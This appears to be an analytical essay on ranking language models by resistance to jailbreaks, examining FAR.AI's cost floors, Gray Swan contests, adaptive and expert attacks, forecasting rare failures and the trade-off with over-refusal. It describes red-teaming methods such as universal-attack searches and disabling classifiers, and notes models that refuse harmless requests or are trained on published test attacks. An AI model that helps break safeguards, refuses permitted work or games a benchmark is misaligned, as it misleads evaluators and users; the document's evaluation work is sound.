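- **Duplication factor** is 1 if the successful attacks are all different. It rises as they become variants of one idea, since an attacker then has fewer independent ways in.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of 1,000 attacks pass the screen, and the chances of passing both tests add up to 20. On average, the attacker tries 50 attacks and makes 17.5 attempts per attack, which costs $87.50. If the duplication factor is 2, the cost rises to $175.

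When no attack works, the chances add up to zero and the cost becomes infinite, so Timm and colleagues replace the sum with 2.996, the constant from the rule of three. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of this kind are universal. An attacker would then need to try at least 334 on average. Multiplying this number by the cost of testing one attack gives a lower bound on the total cost.

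### Why every floor is $14,200

The floors should differ between models because the price per attempt does. Screening should also lower them, yet the floor is $14,200 both with and without it. In the eight cases where FAR.AI found a universal attack, screening cuts the estimated cost by a factor of 4.6 to 10.7. On a model where almost nothing passes the screen, it should cut the cost by a factor of nearly 13, from 103 attempts per attack to about eight.

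Timm and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that they calculated one ceiling for each setting of the formula and applied it to every model without a universal attack. A caption in their sensitivity analysis supports this, since it refers to each configuration's own ceiling, not each model's. If the pool is the 1,000 random attacks, the formula gives $14,200 when all 334 attacks receive the full 103 attempts at about 41 cents per attempt.

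That price is much too high for Grok. FAR.AI also published a simpler average cost, its total spending on random search divided by the number of universal attacks found. It found 63 on Grok at an average of $58, so it spent about $3,700. Each random attack was tried on at least 40 requests, so an attempt cost no more than about 9 cents on average. At that price, without allowing for duplication, Grok's own floor in biology would be between about $240 and $3,100, depending on how many attacks passed the screen. The low end is barely above the $206 estimated for cyber, so the table probably exaggerates how much better Grok's safeguards are in biology than elsewhere.

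The floor also affects the headline figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, describes a spread of more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. This compares an average cost for Grok with a modelled floor for the two unbroken models. Using modelled costs for both, the ratio is 139 in the chemical field and 104 in the radiological and nuclear field, but 87 for explosives and 69 for cyber. The choice of measure also changes which field looks weakest for Grok, since cyber has its lowest average cost, at $24, but the highest modelled cost of the four fields in which it broke.

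### What an attacker would have to spend

Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal attack on one of these models, if one exists. Even if that figure is right for the model, it is a lower bound on the average cost, and many attackers would spend less than the average. If the true share of universal attacks is exactly at the bound, three in 1,000, random searchers would succeed as follows.

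| Spending | Searchers who have succeeded |
|---|---|
| $730 | 5% |
| $1,500 | 10% |
| $9,800 | 50% |
| $14,200 | 63% |
| $42,500 | 95% |

So nearly two thirds of random searchers would succeed before spending the supposed minimum. At this rate, 95% of them would have to spend more than about $730.

The bound also applies only to random draws from this pool. Three in 1,000 of the pool's 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the random test can't rule out hundreds of thousands of universal attacks, and an attacker who chooses well wouldn't search for them at random. The expert's 500 failures give a bound of 0.6% for attacks chosen in the same way, which would halve the floor to $7,100 at the same cost per attack.

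Attackers can also use methods outside the pool. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal attack got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which covers 1,500 particular attacks. It also isn't grounds for ranking GPT-5.6 Sol below Claude Fable 5, unless someone tried equally hard to break both.

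FAR.AI's launch post describes this result more accurately than its press release does. The post says that an attacker would likely need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal attack "in this way", which is close to what the test supports. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost "above $14,200 and rising", but this lower bound rises only if FAR.AI tries more attacks without success. It would be clearer to report, for each unbroken model, the number of attacks tried, the amount spent and the fact that no universal attack was found.

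### Lower bounds for single prompts

For each prompt, Davidov and colleagues calculate a different kind of floor, the number of responses the model should generate without failing with, say, 90% probability.

To make that probability trustworthy, they use conformal prediction, which checks a predictor's predictions against data it hasn't seen and adjusts them. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% lower bound for each of 1,000 new prompts. About 100 of the prompts should fail before their bound. If 150 do, the bounds are too high, and the method lowers them until only about 100 fail early. Censoring complicates this check because if sampling stops before a prompt's bound without a failure, we can't tell whether the bound held. The weights described earlier correct for this.

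The guarantee needs no assumption about how failure times are distributed, but it requires future prompts to resemble those used for the check. Its coverage is also an average over prompts. If the bounds hold for every prompt in a group that makes up 80% of the total, and for only half of the remaining prompts, coverage is still 90%. A tester who cares most about a rare and dangerous kind of prompt may therefore have much less protection than 90%. Davidov and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic and real data support their theory.

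For a single prompt, the exact 90% figures would justify ranking models by these bounds and treating the model with the higher bound as safer. Fresh responses at fixed settings all have the same chance of being unsafe, so a model with a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% probability of producing 105 safe responses in a row, and one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 has the same probability of producing 1,053.

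A lower bound, however, can be correct and still far below the exact figure. Suppose the tester samples one of these models, P, up to 1,000 times per prompt but the safer one, Q, only 50 times. Without further assumptions, the tester can't justify a bound above 50 for Q, while the bound for P could be close to 105. P would then rank higher even though it fails ten times as often. A better predictor can have the same effect as a larger budget because it allows less cautious bounds.

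To show that model Q outlasts model P, the tester needs a lower bound on Q's time to failure that is above an upper bound on P's. An unbroken model has no upper bound, because its failure rate could be zero. Two unbroken models therefore stay tied, however carefully the tester calibrates their lower bounds.

### Spending more on the same test

The most direct way to break a tie is to keep testing until one of the models fails. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every system tested had eventually proved vulnerable, though the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Testers who have that much expert time available can get failure times to compare.

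Public contests can supply even more attempts. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't save their best ideas for a famous one. Of the 24 ranked models, the hardest to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, still broke on 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest broke on 11.4%. If the attempts were spread evenly, Terra faced about 220,000 of them and broke about 660 times. That would be enough to distinguish a 0.3% rate from a 0.4% rate if the attempts were independent, but they aren't, because the same people reuse the same ideas. The breaks also came from only 1,179 of the participants.

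FAR.AI's test would need a much larger budget to make similar progress. Ten times as many random attacks would lower the bound from three in 1,000 to three in 10,000. At the prices FAR.AI paid for Grok and Gemini, that would cost roughly $37,000 to $50,000 per model and might still break neither model.

A larger budget also takes longer to use up, and the calculation assumes that the model stays the same throughout. However, the biosecurity group SecureBio found in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that a model may respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most of the scores it tracked in October and early November were flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to about 57%. A tester who tests one model for a month and another the next month could mistake such a change for a difference between the models. Alternating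 between the models each day reduces this risk.

### Making the test harder

Models that survive the usual test can break under a harder one, in which the tester adapts attacks to each refusal or switches off some of the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how a full set of safeguards can hide a model's weaknesses. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with full production safeguards refused all requests for help with evading the screening of biological orders. But when OpenAI turned off the separate classifiers that check for biological misuse, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

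To rank the models, the tester has to assume that their order under the harder test is the same as under normal use. This can easily be false when safeguards are layered. The following example uses two invented services and assumes that the layers fail independently.

| | Model complies | Filter misses the response | Harmful answer reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service R | 20% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
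| Service S | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |

S looks ten times as safe as R with the filters off, but R is ten times as safe as S with them on. Testing without the filters is still useful for someone who wants to know what happens if they fail, or who plans to run the model without them.

Adaptive attacks don't remove any safeguards, so they are closer to what a determined attacker would do. But an attack developed against one model may do worse on another for reasons unrelated to general robustness, so each model should face its own adaptive search, with the same budget and starting material.

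### Counting partial failures

A tester can also score partial failures. In FAR.AI's test, a model whose worst attack worked on 70% of requests and one whose worst attack worked on 5% would both count as unbroken. Publishing the highest success rate of any attack would separate them without further testing. Counting single harmful answers instead of universal attacks has a similar effect. Gray Swan measures the chance of a break within one attempt, which gives newer models all a number. On chemical misuse, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The order is the same on biological misuse, at 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

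Other scores grade the content of the answer. Scale AI's *Fortress* has a separate marking scheme for each of more than 1,010 prompts, and a panel of models applies it. The average risk score can differ between two models that never give a complete harmful answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale that grades an attack from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scale could help testers agree on how to score a partial failure, although it grades attacks rather than models. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

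Composite scores need more care. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. If two models refuse every harmful request, the one that answers more harmless requests scores higher. The higher score isn't evidence that the model is harder to break, though it may be a good reason to buy it. Scale AI avoids this problem by ranking models on risk and reporting unnecessary refusals separately.

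All these scores assume that models with more partial failures would also reach a full failure sooner. This assumption can fail, as with Model F, which gave a hedged half-answer on attempt 2 but nothing worse in 100 attempts. The tester can check the assumption by calculating a C-index for the partial score, but this uses only pairs in which at least one model was broken. Even if the score predicts failure among weak models, it may not order the strongest ones correctly.

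### Forecasting from rare failures

Extrapolation uses the chance of failure on each request instead of waiting for failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied models that behave safely in a small trial but fail after release, when they receive billions of requests. They estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of requests increases. This let them use a small test to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many requests.

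An invented example shows how this might separate two unbroken models. The first three columns of figures give the highest elicitation probabilities found in tests of different sizes, and the last column extrapolates the trend.

| | 100 requests | 1,000 requests | 10,000 requests | Forecast for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model T | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Model U | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,250 |

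If the tester sent each request once, both models would probably get through all 10,000 without failing. U has had the higher worst-case failure probability in every test so far, but T's grows tenfold with each tenfold increase in requests, while U's doubles. The forecast is therefore that T is more likely to produce a serious failure after release.

This ranking depends on the trend continuing beyond the data. A small error in the slope becomes a large error after two more tenfold steps. The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the tested ones, which is reasonable for ordinary users but doubtful for attackers who learn from each refusal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A forecast based on unconnected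 requests would not account for this weakening.

The method also needs probabilities above zero. A developer with access to the model's internal word probabilities can calculate the chance of a specified harmful response even if it is one in a billion. An outside tester who sees only the responses has to estimate that chance by repeating the request, and 100 safe responses are compatible with any chance from zero to about 3%. If every request to both models produces 100 safe responses, the tester has no trend to extrapolate, and the models remain tied.

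## Testing whether the top-ranked model is the safer one

Suppose model A withstands three times as many attempts as model B on the same 200 requests. Readers may take this to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A lasted longer than B in this test | Equal conditions, similar judge error for both models, and a gap larger than chance would produce |
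| A would last longer against other attackers or with a larger budget | The same order in tests that change the attacker and the budget |
| A would cause less harm in use | How serious the failures are, how often people attack each model, and what a successful attacker gains |

The test's records can show that A lasted longer, but the tester also has to check the conditions and the judge, and rule out luck in the choice of requests. A simple way to check for luck is to draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, rank the models again, and do this 1,000 times. If A comes first in 990 of the rankings, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few unusual requests. If A comes first in only 600, there is no clear winner from this test.

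Both results must also come from the same kind of system. If the tester reaches A through a consumer app with its own filters and B through a bare programming interface, the gap may come from the filters rather than the models.

To test the prediction that A would outlast B under other conditions, the tester has to change the conditions and see whether the order holds. A claim about harm depends on people's behaviour as well as the model's, so a laboratory test can support it only indirectly.

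### A larger budget

If two models' survival curves cross, their order depends on where the test stops. The tester can first check for this in the existing data by ranking the models as if the test had stopped after 10, 25, 50 and 100 attempts. Talokar and colleagues' five models kept their order as the number of strategies grew. The existing data can't show a crossing beyond the attempt budget, so to look for one, the tester has to test at least some of the models for longer.

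Research on image models shows that a short test can be misleading. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 image encoders, networks that turn an image into numbers for other software to use. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and made small changes to 994 images to cause wrong answers, refining each change over either 10 or 200 steps. An encoder's survival rate is the share of its correct answers that stay correct under attack. This rate fell from 60.1% with 10 steps to 8.4% with 200 for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

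The 10-step survival rates had almost no relation to these losses (rank correlation −0.006). The 10-step and 200-step rankings can still be related. If the losses were independent of the 10-step survival rates and varied as much between encoders, and both were normally distributed, the 10-step and 200-step survival rates would have a correlation of 0.71, and about three quarters of encoder pairs would keep their order. A short test can therefore rank most pairs correctly without predicting which models' survival rates will fall sharply in a longer test.

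Another number from the same short test did predict the losses. Huang and colleagues also ran a one-step attack and measured how much each attack reduced the margin, which is the classifier's lead for the right answer over its closest rival. They then calculated what they call drift:

drift = (margin lost to the 10-step attack − margin lost to the one-step attack) / margin loss predicted by a straight-line forecast from the original image

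High drift means that the extra steps were already helping the attacker a lot. Drift's rank correlation with the later loss was 0.811, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.95 after allowing for encoders of the same family. The correlation was 0.882 in a separate group of 11 encoders. Suppose a tester can run the 200-step attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders. Choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by survival rate finds five, and a random choice would find between four and five on average. The 200-step test took 41 hours on graphics processors, compared with about two hours for the 10-step test.

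By analogy, a language model that breaks on many new requests late in the test should be tested for longer. This is only a hypothesis, since Huang and colleagues tested no language models.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 image classifiers with built-in defences. They plotted the share of images each classifier still got right as they raised the "budget", their word for the size of the change an attacker may make to an image. Each plot is a survival curve with budget in place of time. Public leaderboards usually report one point on this curve, at a standard budget.

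At the standard size of change to the images, the defence labelled C19 got 71.1% of images right and C9 got 58.9%. With larger changes, C9 did better. Scionis and colleagues show one other pair that swaps places only beyond the standard size. They also ranked the classifiers at ten sizes. For one way of measuring the change, 17 of the 20 classifiers of small images moved by at least five places. For another, all ten classifiers of larger images moved by at least two. Some of these moves may be between classifiers with nearly equal scores, so they don't show how large the differences in score were.

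Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a size by ranking the classifiers by the area under the curve, a measure similar to the restricted mean survival time. They divide each classifier's area by that of an imaginary classifier that does as well on each image as the best real one for that image. C9 scores 60.4% and C19 59.5%, almost a tie. But the score doesn't remove the need to decide which sizes matter, because C19 is still the better choice for anyone who expects changes of the standard size, where it is 12 points better.

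More attack effort, by contrast, hardly affected this ranking. Scionis and colleagues measured effort in forward and backward passes through the model, and compared 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The order stayed the same in six of eight comparisons and changed only slightly in the other two. By the same count, Huang and colleagues' 10-step attack used about 200 passes and their 200-step attack about 4,000, so the large losses they found appeared below the lowest effort that Scionis and colleagues tried. Defences matter too, since four encoders trained to resist attack lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps. Rankings seem least stable when the attack is weak and the models have little protection.

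Both teams used attacks that rely on the classifier's internal calculations and search through tiny changes to an image. Testers of commercial language models usually see only text. The two studies are a reason to check whether the order holds at a larger budget, but they don't show how often it would change for language models.

One argument by Scionis and colleagues does carry over, because it depends only on logic. If the tester keeps the earliest failure that any attacker has found for each request, adding attackers can lower a model's survival curve but never raise it. Suppose five attackers together have broken the current leader on 10 of 100 requests, and one of them has already broken a new model on 30. The other four can't reduce that number, so the new model is weaker against this group of attackers. A short test can therefore rule out a new model for first place, but it can't show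 that the model belongs there.

### Different attackers

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 language models. Three of the tests measure resistance to attacks meant to produce harmful answers. Two of these use fixed sets of attacks, and in the third an attacking model adapts its requests to the target's replies. The table shows the percentage of safe responses from two of the models.

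| Attack set | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 99.10 | 98.82 |
| The other fixed set | 97.12 | 96.80 |
| Adaptive set | 38 | 75 |
| Average | 78.1 | 90.2 |

(The study lists these models as Grok 4.1 and GPT-5, but the versions tested are the smaller ones named here.)

A tester with only the fixed sets would have ranked Grok first, by about three responses in a thousand. That doesn't really contradict the adaptive set, because both models score so close to the maximum on the fixed sets that the difference means little. Only the adaptive set separates the two, so it would be a mistake to publish an order based on the fixed sets alone.

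Deniz and colleagues also compared each model's scores on different categories of attack. Within a test, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points, compared with 17 points for tests of harmful requests without special attacks. They conclude that a model's resistance to one style of attack barely predicts its resistance to another. This holds for absolute scores but not necessarily for ranks, because the order stays the same if one style of attack lowers every model's score by 40 points.

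FAR.AI's results look more reassuring. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of random and expert attacks in each of five fields. The rank correlation across the ten model-field pairs was 0.93. They infer that the expert exploited the same weak points as the random attacks, but more effectively.

Much of this agreement may come from how similar the two sets of attacks are. A single expert built the expert attacks from the same techniques as the random ones and spread them evenly over the same 23 basic strategies, and neither set adapts to the model's replies. The correlation also covers only Grok and Gemini, the two models that broke. It shows that random and expert attacks expose similar weaknesses in those models, but two models provide only one ordering to check. The correlation provides no evidence on how Claude Fable 5 compares with GPT-5.6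 Sol.

Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Attacks adapted to a particular defence have broken defences that withstood fixed attacks. A ranking based on fixed attacks is therefore least reliable for the top models, which is the part of the ranking buyers use most.

To check a ranking across attackers, the tester should choose attackers that differ as much as possible, including at least one that adapts. The tester can then leave out one attacker at a time, rank the models using the others, and count how many pairs of models the omitted attacker puts in the same order. High agreement is weak evidence if the attackers are similar, but much stronger if they include a fixed set of attacks, an adaptive attacker and a human expert.

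### What hours of expert work can show

Human experts adapt as they work, so the hours they need are closer to what a determined attacker would need. In Davies's figures from the UK AI Security Institute, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, a 42-fold increase. How much of such a difference could be luck?

Suppose two equally skilled teams test the same model, and each has the same constant chance of breaking it in any hour. The probability that one team takes at least k times as long as the other is 2/(k + 1). Luck alone therefore produces a difference of at least threefold half the time, at least tenfold 18% of the time, and at least 42-fold about 5% of the time. So luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but it could easily explain the difference between 3 hours and 9.

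Differences between teams are harder to rule out. The following invented example has two teams and two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Team 2 | 10 hours | 30 hours |

Both teams need three times as long to break B. But if team 2 had tested only A and team 1 only B, the published figures would be 10 hours for A and 6 hours for B, and A would rank first. When every team tests every model, the difference in skill affects both models equally.

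Using more teams also reduces the effect of luck. With five equally skilled teams per model, a threefold difference between the average times happens by chance about 10% of the time instead of half the time. This assumes the teams work independently, since a team that hears how another succeeded will need far less time.

Times recorded by different teams can still support narrower claims. If one team broke a model in 10 minutes, another skilled attacker may be able to do the same. If a second team gave up on a different model after 40 hours, that time is right-censored, and the first team might have broken that model much sooner.

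### Failures that matter

A ranking by the number of successful attacks counts attacks in every field equally. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal attacks on Grok 4.3 in biology but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal attacks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more in total. The newer model would rank as less safe by that total, but someone mainly worried about biological weapons would prefer it.

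Failures within a field also differ in severity. Suppose two invented models have constant failure rates:

| | Chance of a harmful answer per attempt | Share of harmful answers that give serious help | Mean attempts to a harmful answer | Mean attempts to serious help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 50 | 167 |
| Model B | 5% | 2% | 20 | 1,000 |

A ranks first if the test stops at any harmful answer, but B lasts six times as long before it gives serious help.

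Even a specific and complete answer may be wrong. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were usable and on topic, but not whether they were correct or would help someone do harm. Earlier research found that attacks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. If two models fail equally often, the more capable one is therefore probably more dangerous.

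The choice of requests also adds uncertainty. Outside experts reviewed half of FAR.AI's 360 requests, and their ratings agreed less in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with legitimate knowledge. According to Timm and colleagues, every model refused almost all of these requests as harmful when there was no attack. The failures are therefore unlikely to have been ordinary helpfulness, but this doesn't show how much damage each answer could do.

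A model can also rank high because its developer trained it on the attacks in the test, and such training can be specific to those attacks. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 classifiers of small images, the defence C6 came first against the type of image change its developers had trained it to resist, but 13th, 14th and 16th against the other three types.

For language models, published prompts are the most obvious risk. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked well-known prompts word for word, so they rewrote most of them. A public leaderboard creates the same problem. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication, and the report recommends defending against combinations of common attacks. If the next Gemini model withstands every attack in the pool, its general defences may have improved, or Google may have trained it on that pool.

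New attacks can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an old set and a new set each break the previous version of a model on 20% of requests, so they are about equally strong. If the old set breaks the next version on 1% of requests and the new set on 18%, the developer has mostly learned to block the old set. If both rates fall to 1%, the improvement is more general. The tester has to keep the new set private until the developer finishes training.

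### Refusal and lack of ability

A model that refused every request would come first in any ranking by time to failure, but it would be useless. The tester can send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to find out whether a model lasts longer because it recognises harmful requests or because it refuses too much.

Deniz and colleagues did this for all their models and found that those that resisted attacks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests (correlation −0.39, 95% interval −0.54 to −0.20). Squaring the correlation gives 0.15, so over-refusal accounts for only about 15% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

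| Model | Resistance to attacks | Answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 47.4 | 94.4 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about a third of the harmless requests, more than GPT-5 mini did, and also resisted attacks less well, so GPT-5 mini ranks above it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini can't be ranked this way because each is better on one measure. The two measures therefore give only a partial order, and a buyer has to decide how much unnecessary refusal is acceptable.

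A weak model may last longer because it can't do what the attacker asks. Among the four Llama 3 models in the same study, the smallest had the best score for resistance to attacks and the largest had the worst:

| Model | Parameters | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 47.8 |

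One explanation is that a small model often fails to follow a complicated attack or give a usable answer. The scores don't prove this, because the models come from different releases and their safety training may differ. Llama 4, which is larger still, breaks the pattern with a score of 56.4. The Qwen3.5 models show the opposite pattern. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, scores 54.5, and the one with 4 billion scores 98.6.

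The tester can check this explanation by giving each model harmless tasks of the same form and difficulty as the harmful ones. If a model fails those too, its long survival is weak evidence that its safeguards work. The judge should also record whether each safe response was a refusal or a failed attempt to help, because a model that tries to help and fails will stop being harmless once its developer makes it more capable.

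Lack of ability can also make a model look less safe than it is. A judge that checks for specific detail but not for accuracy may count confident nonsense as a harmful answer. The weak model then fails early, although its answers would give an attacker little help.

### How people use the models

The number of attacks on a model depends on who uses it and for what. Suppose model A fails on one attack in 1,000 and model B on one in 100. If A receives a million attacks a month and B receives 10,000, A produces 1,000 harmful answers and B produces 100. A ranking therefore doesn't show total harm, and B's lower total doesn't make it the safer choice for the same users.

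An attacker who fails with one model may also look for another that will help, as Timm and colleagues warn. A company that uses A instead of B in its app reduces the chance that the app gives harmful answers. But if B stays on the market, a determined attacker can use it directly, and the total harm may hardly change. That total depends heavily on the weakest model that is capable enough and easy to reach.

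Time to failure also measures only the work of whoever finds an attack first. Once someone publishes a working method, others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. A test that ends at the first failure doesn't measure how long the developer takes to do that. A model that takes 100 hours to break may do more harm than one that takes 50 hours if the first model's developer needs two months to respond and the second's needs a day.

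The ranking also depends on the app's purpose. Deniz and colleagues combined nine scores, including resistance to attacks, and weighted them differently for each of six uses, such as healthcare and programming. Among the 15 models with the highest overall scores, an average of 27% of pairs changed order from one use to another. GPT-4o came first for research and 14th for programming. The researchers chose the weights by their own judgement, and other reasonable weights would give other orders.

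None of these studies compares its ranking with records of actual misuse. That comparison would give the most direct evidence of whether a higher-ranked model causes less harm, if it accounted for how many users each model has and how closely each company looks for misuse.

### When the gap is large

A ranking can still be convincing when the difference between two models is very large. Of FAR.AI's 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,000 random attacks split the models the same way, with 63 universal against Grok, 18 against Gemini and none against the other two.

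This division held up in every check Timm and colleagues made. It appeared with both random and expert attacks, under every setting of their cost formula, and in every field except biology, where no model broke. The judge's known errors are far too small to explain it.

Claude Fable 5 might still rank above Gemini if it were tested with an adaptive attack. Random search already finds a universal attack on Gemini for an average of $278, and new methods could only lower that cost. For Gemini to rank higher, someone would have to break Claude Fable 5 for even less, which is possible but would require a weakness that 1,500 fixed attacks missed.

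Evidence from Deniz and colleagues also suggests that broad groups are more stable than exact places. They ranked their models 10,000 times, each time with a random set of weights for the nine scores. The same four models shared first place in 82% of the rankings, but eight models came first at least once. A tester who finds this pattern should publish groups and order the models within a group only where that order has passed the same checks. For FAR.AI's four models, that would put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the top group, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and then Grok 4.5.
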